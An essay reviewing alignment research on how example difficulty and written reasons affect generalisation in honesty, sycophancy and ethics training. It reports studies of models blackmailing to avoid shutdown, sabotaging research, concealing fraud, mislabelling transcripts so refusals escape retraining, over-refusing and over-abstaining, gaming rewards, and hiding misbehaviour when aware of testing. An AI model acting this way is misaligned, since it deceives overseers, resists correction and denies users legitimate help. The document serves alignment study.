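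The remedy is to reward abstention only when the model fails every attempt in the group. If any answer is right, an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. In the hard group above, this raises the right answer's value to 2.65 and lowers each abstention's to −0.38. Training also starts with a stage in which only right answers are rewarded on some questions, so that the model can improve its recall before it learns to abstain. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge multiple-choice science questions. The remaining answers in each case are abstentions.

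| Training | Natural Questions, right | Wrong | BioASQ, right | Wrong | ARC-Challenge, right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 81.7% | 18.0% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| SFT with "I don't know" | 24.8% | 18.4% | 27.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 71.9% | 10.0% |
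| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 80.0% | 10.9% |

KARL gave about as many right answers as the untrained model and removed most of the wrong ones on the first two tests. The fixed reward from *TruthRL* left fewer wrong answers but lost more right ones, so the better choice depends on how serious errors are. SFT with "I don't know" transferred badly: the model abstained on 87.8% of the science questions, although it had answered 81.7% of them correctly before training. *TruthRL* reports a similar failure on school mathematics, where a model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the problems. Both teams call this baseline R-Tuning, but they relabel unknown questions with "I don't know", whereas the original method appended "I am unsure" to a correct answer. Like over-refusal, excessive abstention can look like good behaviour on a test that counts only errors.

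The fixed reward reduced correct answers more for the model that was weaker on these questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 23.0% of Natural Questions right, compared with Llama's 38.7%. After training with the fixed reward, Qwen abstained on 83.0% and got 11.9% right, while Llama abstained on 53.6% and got 34.9% right. The group calculation predicts this pattern when more of the pool is hard for a model. However, Qwen also abstained much more before training, and two models from different families are weak evidence about the effect of model strength.

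*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward more gradually, for models that search the web before answering. The reward for abstaining is roughly one minus the model's estimated chance of success. When that chance is 80%, the model earns about 0.8 on average by answering and 0.2 by abstaining. At 20%, the figures are reversed. The method sets a small minimum for this estimate, such as 5%, so that the model doesn't give up too soon on hard questions. Like the *TruthRL* and *KARL* experiments, this one changes the reward for hard questions but doesn't compare training on them with training on easy ones.

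Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge in more than 40 topics, and at its launch in November 2025 all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't get right. In October and November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Knowing more doesn't guarantee a lower rate. In one ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 43, so it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or nearly three quarters of those it didn't get right. The lowest hallucination rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B,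 a very small model. A model can get a rate that low by abstaining on almost every question it can't answer, but also by abstaining on almost every question, including ones it could answer.

### Sycophancy and claims the model can judge

A model can also be dishonest about something it knows. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) showed instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM models absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them, but when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Larger models were also more sycophantic on questions of opinion. In PaLM models without instruction tuning, going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised the rate at which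 answers matched the user's view by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0%.

The team created training examples from 17 public language datasets. Each example included a claim, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and a user's opinion of it. The claim could be true or false, and the user agreed or disagreed at random. The target answer depended only on whether the claim was true. A model that can judge the claim can reduce its loss by ignoring the user's opinion. If it can't judge the claim, neither the claim nor the opinion helps it predict the target, and it may learn to answer at random.

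The researchers therefore removed the hard examples. They showed each model 100,000 claims without the user's opinion and deleted the ones it got wrong, so each model trained on a different set. After 1,000 training steps, the larger models rejected the absurd sums almost perfectly even when the user endorsed them, although the training data contained no mathematics. Agreement with the user on questions of opinion also fell, by 4.7% to 10.0% depending on the model.

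The filter mattered for the larger models tested. The 62-billion-parameter model was close to perfect on the sums with the filter and behaved erratically without it. The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with every false sum either way. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that it had passed the filter by guessing. With two options, half of all guesses are right. A model that can judge 20% of the claims and guesses on the rest therefore gets 60% right, but only a third of those correct answers are on claims it can judge. For a model that can judge 90% of the claims, that share is 95%. Sampling several answers to each claim would have made the filter stricter and might have helped the small model, but the team left such changes to future work.

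This study varies both difficulty and model size, and its results support easier data. Removing claims that a model couldn't judge helped the stronger model and made no difference to the weaker one. The stronger model's "easy" set was still harder in absolute terms than the weaker model's, because the stronger model could judge more claims. The experiment doesn't settle whether, among claims a model can judge, the difficult ones teach more than the obvious ones.

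### From admitting errors to admitting hidden goals

Some of the most distant transfer in honesty training came from very simple questions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) generated 385 high-school-level questions and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 conversations, two per question. The assistant answered correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant replied honestly.

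The researchers tested the training on tasks of 20 to 150 turns in which the system prompt contained a hidden goal and an instruction to keep it secret. In one task, the model planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside address. The researchers then asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and scored the replies by F1, which combines the share of hidden goals that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original model denied everything and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The training made the model more likely to admit the hidden goal but no less likely to pursue it.

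Li, Phuong and Tan didn't vary the difficulty of the questions, so their result shows that easy examples can be enough for this kind of transfer, not that they are better than hard ones. A 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li comes closer to comparing the two. They took exam questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly 40% to 80% of the time and varied the false answer the model learned to confess. In one version, the false answer was an option the model never chose, and in the other it was one of the model's own mistakes. A model's own mistakes should be harder for it to recognize, so one might expect them to be the better training material.

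Training on the model's own mistakes transferred much less well than training on errors it never made. The researchers presented right or wrong answers as the model's own and told it to defend them and conceal any mistake. After training on errors it never made, the model admitted wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it disowned right ones. After training on its own mistakes, the difference was 5 points, no better than before training. The gap between the two methods was even larger on the hidden-goal tasks. But training on errors it never made also made the model less accurate. On factual questions that the original model could answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% after training on its own mistakes and 9% for the untrained model in the same test.

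How firmly the model believed its mistakes doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers compared mistakes that made up an average of 13% of the model's answers to a question with mistakes that made up 65%, and matched the two sets for question difficulty. Training on either set transferred equally poorly. The results come from one model and mostly from one training run each, so they are only a reason to test the source of the errors separately from how hard they are to spot.

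General honesty data can help as well. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of Anthropic's research from November 2025, reports that generic honesty fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five kinds of test. The models were deliberately dishonest, and *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* gives their number as 32. Detecting lies may generalize less easily. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that detectors trained on some kinds of lie transferred poorly to others, and that larger models given only a prompt often did better.

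### Subtle errors and serious gaming

Bad behaviour can generalize too, which gives another way to test the effect of difficulty. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer begins to behave badly in other areas. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, and produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtle ones contained more technical detail.

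GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers, whether the errors were subtle or obvious. For example, a version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Misalignment spread slightly further after training on subtle errors than on obvious ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the researchers classed absurd answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers.

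Response length could also affect the result if the extra technical detail made the subtle answers longer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently minor features of the training data had large effects on misalignment. Differences in response length explained most of the apparent, almost immediate recovery after training on a few good examples. Wang and colleagues keep the questions fixed and change only the answers, so their comparison is a fairly clean test of subtlety. However, the difference they found is small and depends on scoring, so it is weak evidence that subtle examples generalize better.

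Stronger models may be more susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and its severity rose with model size (a correlation of 0.67). Models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided misalignment and kept more than 90% of the task performance. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, the damage from training on unknown facts also came late in training.

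Gaming a reward can also lead to other kinds of dishonesty. Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks in which it exploited flaws in the scoring. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Denison and colleagues (2024) found that training away easily spotted gaming reduced more serious gaming but did not eliminate it. Honest behaviour can therefore carry over partially from easy cases to harder ones, and a developer who tests only the easy cases would miss the gaming that remains.

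## Ethical dilemmas: is it the difficulty or the explanation?

In the honesty experiments, the target answer often mattered more than the difficulty of the question. The same could be true of ethical conduct, because hard dilemmas usually come with carefully reasoned answers. If a model behaves better after training on these dilemmas, the cause could be their difficulty, the reasoning in the answers, or both. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in simulations.

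### Training on dilemmas like those in the test

In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several developers in fictional workplaces where they could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, and some did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company reduced this behaviour in later models. Its main measure is the average rate of misconduct on three honeypots, which are scenarios staged to tempt a model to misbehave. They test for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a finished assistant with safety training, misbehaved 22% of the time.

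The team's explanation is that the safety training for Claude 4 models was almost entirely chat, with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

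The researchers tried training on scenarios similar to the test. They had Claude generate dilemmas in which an AI could achieve a strongly held goal by unethical means, and removed every transcript in which the assistant acted unethically. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

Changing the answers worked much better. The researchers generated them with an extra instruction in the system prompt, then removed that instruction before training. The most effective instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. Training on the resulting answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

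The AIs in two published excerpts both behave well, but the one written with the instruction gives much more attention to its reasons. In the excerpt written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged propellers has a chance to sabotage a rival system. It analyses its goals at length, then rules out sabotage in a sentence. In the other excerpt, an AI has a chance to falsify performance data. It explains why that would be deceptive, acknowledges that the performance measure is unfair, and decides to object through proper channels. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the gain.

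A model trained on scenarios so close to the test can pass it and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose production training included these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them.

### The difficult advice data

Kutasov and colleagues therefore created a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In an example the researchers chose at random, a security architect for a power grid says that attacks now move faster than staff can approve countermeasures, and asks how much of the network an automated system should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude declines to give a number, because operations staff,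 executives and perhaps regulators should make that decision. It suggests automating only easily reversible measures, speeding up the approval process, and first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

To make the data, the team took Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and divided it into sections. Claude generated difficult scenarios based on these sections, drafted a prompt for each scenario, and then reviewed and rewrote the prompt. It then answered the prompt, having been instructed to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to match it as closely as possible.

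Training on only 3 million tokens of this data reduced misconduct on the honeypots to about 1%, the same rate as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct, beating the models trained on the small and large sets of test-like dilemmas. The advice data contains only conversations with users, while the honeypots require a model to act by itself with tools, so the improvement on the honeypots is a clear case of out-of-distribution generalization.

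### What the ablations changed

The researchers then left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. Without the final rewrite of the answers, misconduct was 19%, barely below the 22% before training. Without the rewrite of the prompts, it was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full method. This suggests that the explanation matters, but it doesn't establish that difficulty is irrelevant.

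But the prompt rewrite was mainly meant to make the prompts more realistic. The guidance for Claude listed several faults in the drafts: users introduced themselves by name, supplied too much background and wrote in neat paragraphs. It also listed a strength to preserve, which was that the drafts put the model in difficult situations. The dilemmas were therefore already hard before the rewrite, and the 2% result doesn't show what would happen with easy ones.

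The answer rewrite also doesn't isolate the effect of explanation, because Claude was asked to bring each answer closer to the constitution, which could change the advice as well as the reasons for it. The earlier comparison is better evidence about reasons, because the assistant resisted the temptation in both sets of transcripts. But the added instruction in that comparison named particular values, such as honesty and respect for human decisions, so the answers may have differed in which values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them.

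The experiment did not include easy questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of explanation, a developer would need four datasets of equal size: easy and hard questions, each with plain and with carefully reasoned answers. If easy questions with reasoned answers also reduced misconduct to about 1%, the hard dilemmas would be unnecessary. If they reduced it only to 10%, difficulty would matter too. The two effects may still be hard to separate, because an easy question leaves less to explain.

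A remark in the appendix is the closest thing to evidence that difficulty helps. The team tested an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which makes the model more likely to misbehave. The researchers report that keeping this instruction in the training prompt, followed by a very well-behaved answer, reduced misconduct more than leaving it out. The instruction makes the example harder because it lowers the probability of the good answer, and SFT changes a model more when the target answer is improbable. However, the honeypots also give the model a goal to pursue forcefully, so the instruction may have helped by making the training more like the test.

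The closest parallel in human learning is the worked-example effect. The rewritten answers work through a problem step by step, and Claude Sonnet 4, although very capable, may have been a novice in the relevant sense because it had had almost no practice at acting ethically as an agent. The parallel is loose because students who study worked examples are usually tested on similar problems, whereas this model was trained on advice to other people and tested on its own conduct. The human research also suggests that explanations would help less once a model has had more practice, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

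### Explanations without dilemmas

The same study suggests that a model can learn from reasons without any hard questions. The researchers trained raw models on documents that discuss the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave admirably, followed by ordinary chat data. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary challenging conversations with users. The stories explained the characters' reasons as well as describing their actions, but the researchers aren't sure which part of the stories made the difference. The method also needed much more data than the advice did. One version used over 300 million tokens, compared with 3 million for the advice.

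Studies of similar documents disagree. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and that the effect shrank but persisted after later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested documents from that project on a model similar to o4-mini, using about 340 million tokens between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but on tests of agents it did no better or worse on average than a model without the documents. On realistic chat tests, documents about badly behaved AI helped about as much as those about well-behaved AI, perhaps because both made alignment more prominent.

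The two companies' experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. The documents in the OpenAI test were mostly fictional cases in which an AI chose the right action, while Anthropic's also discussed the constitution. OpenAI left out safety training to measure the documents' effect alone. In Anthropic's experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour, and the two kinds of training seemed to strengthen each other.

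### Refusals with and without written reasons

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared explained and unexplained answers more directly. They fine-tuned three raw models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. One version of each model learned only the answers, and another learned from reasoning written by GPT-4o to explain why a request was safe or harmful before responding. They trained a third version on a different mixture of prompts with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model.

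StrongREJECT contains plain harmful requests and simply disguised versions of them, and the WildJailbreak prompts are more varied attacks. The StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak columns show attack success rates, and the last column shows the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest, so lower is better in every column.

| Base model | Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
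| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with reasons | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasons | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasons | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

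Adding reasons made all three models refuse fewer harmless prompts, by 17 to 38 percentage points, without making them easier to attack on StrongREJECT. This is unusual, because refusal training that makes models safer often makes them refuse more harmless prompts too. Part of the drop could come from the measurement, since the researchers detected these refusals by searching for typical phrases and could miss refusals worded differently after a long explanation. Adding reasons hardly helped against the WildJailbreak attacks.

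SFT with and without reasons used matched prompts, so this comparison tests the effect of explanation with difficulty held constant. It suggests that reasons can improve generalization on their own, but mainly by helping models recognize harmless requests. However, Llama answered 31.5% of 200 general knowledge questions correctly when trained with reasons, compared with 35.5% without them, and the models trained with reasons wrote longer answers, which took more computation.

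None of the three methods did well on every measure. ORPO left the fewest harmful answers but refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the models for refusal behaviour that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, leaves general ability intact and can be corrected with small edits. No method achieved all three.

### Outside replications

LASR Callum, a non-profit group, tried the difficult advice method on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model already trained as an assistant. According to the group's model card, the training data included only 291 advice examples, which made up 20% of about 1.5 million tokens. The rest was general instruction data. On ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to reach their targets, the misconduct rate fell from 37.2% to 19.2%, a drop of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 27). Of the 78 scenarios,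 15 changed from misconduct to good behaviour and one changed the other way.

A later card on FriendliAI gives results for different shares of advice, with the total amount of training held constant.

| Misconduct rate on each test | Untrained model | 10% advice | 20% advice | 40% advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment | 65.5% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 19.5% |
| ODCV-Bench | 37.2% | 24.7% | 19.2% | 15.4% |

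More advice led to less misconduct on both tests, so the effect is unlikely to come from fine-tuning in general. A run on general data alone would be a better control than the untrained model. The replication's advice examples included the model's private reasoning, while Anthropic's contained only the answer the user sees. Neither study included easy advice, so the replication supports the method but doesn't show which part of it works.

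OpenAI has found similar transfer with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated conversations in twelve areas, such as health, law and engineering, to train traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They designed the cases to be challenging, with competing values or uncertain facts, so that neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. In one case, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and the good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet. Each case had specific criteria for scoring the answer.

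This data made up 5% of the training, and the comparison model used ordinary data instead. The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the dataset, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. In another run, where all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. Again, the gains could come from the difficulty of the cases, the detailed scoring criteria, or both, because the researchers compared the data with ordinary training and not with easier cases scored in the same way.

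It is hard to predict how far training on a value will spread from a description of that value. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four raw models on each of 49 values separately and measured how this affected the models' adherence to other values. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). The similarity of the models' internal activity when they applied the two values was a much better predictor (0.45). Dilemmas that look unrelated to a person may therefore be closely related for a model, which could help explain why training on advice about a power grid reduces blackmail.

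The benefit may also be easy to lose. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) examined a related method that trains a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the aligned behaviour while leaving the model's general abilities intact, so testing those abilities alone would not reveal the loss.

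### Does the strength of the base model matter?

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Sonnet models and the smaller Haiku models, and say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but those models' training also changed in other ways. The team adds that other developers' models may respond differently, and that its methods can't replace well-designed rewards in reinforcement learning.

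*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) provides a little evidence on the effect of model size. It used reinforcement learning to train models on moral reasoning, then gave them harmful personas to try to make them behave badly as agents. At 27 billion parameters, the training reduced the average damage from these attacks by about four fifths. Results at 9 billion parameters pointed the same way but were less certain, so they don't show whether the larger model benefited more. Attacks framed as fiction still worked at both sizes. The 27-billion-parameter model also lost about 11.5 percentage points of accuracy on a standard ethics test, which the paper attributes to changed answers rather than a formatting problem.

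None of these experiments trained both weak and strong models on both easy and hard dilemmas, so it remains untested whether a stronger model needs harder dilemmas or can manage with less explanation.

### What the original tests now miss

The original blackmail scenario has become a poor test of new models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models from different developers on published versions of the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios, and none carried out the harmful action. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers these scenarios because they have been public for so long, and it calls for harder, less public ones.

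In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched then-current models for new failures and found four kinds: secretly sabotaging research, helping to conceal fraud, mislabelling transcripts and coaching an employee to leak confidential information. They ran the main scenarios 20 times per model. In the sabotage scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs. The Claude models never interfered secretly, but Opus 4.6 openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, and the newer Opus 4.8 did so in five. In the fraud scenario, Opus 4.8 tampered with company records once, while DeepSeek V4 did so every time.

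The mislabelling experiment is the most relevant to training on ethical reasons. A model had to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would be penalized, it did so 3.3% of the time. With a stricter definition of compliance, it labelled 92.2% of the transcripts correctly. With the looser definition and an explicit option to decline, it still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

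In these cases a model identifies an ethical problem but then acts without authority or gives a false report, when it could have refused openly. Training a model to reason about values might encourage this behaviour, or might reduce it, since the power grid example teaches the model to leave important decisions to people. Lynch and colleagues did not compare models with and without such training. Their rates can't be used to rank developers, because they looked for scenarios that would make particular models fail and the transcripts concerned issues that Claude models often treat as morally important.

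Models may also behave well on the old test partly because they recognize it as a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas resembling the test, so the increase fits the concern that such training can hide a problem without fully removing it. Repeating the experiment on a model trained only with difficult advice would show whether the more distant training data avoids this.
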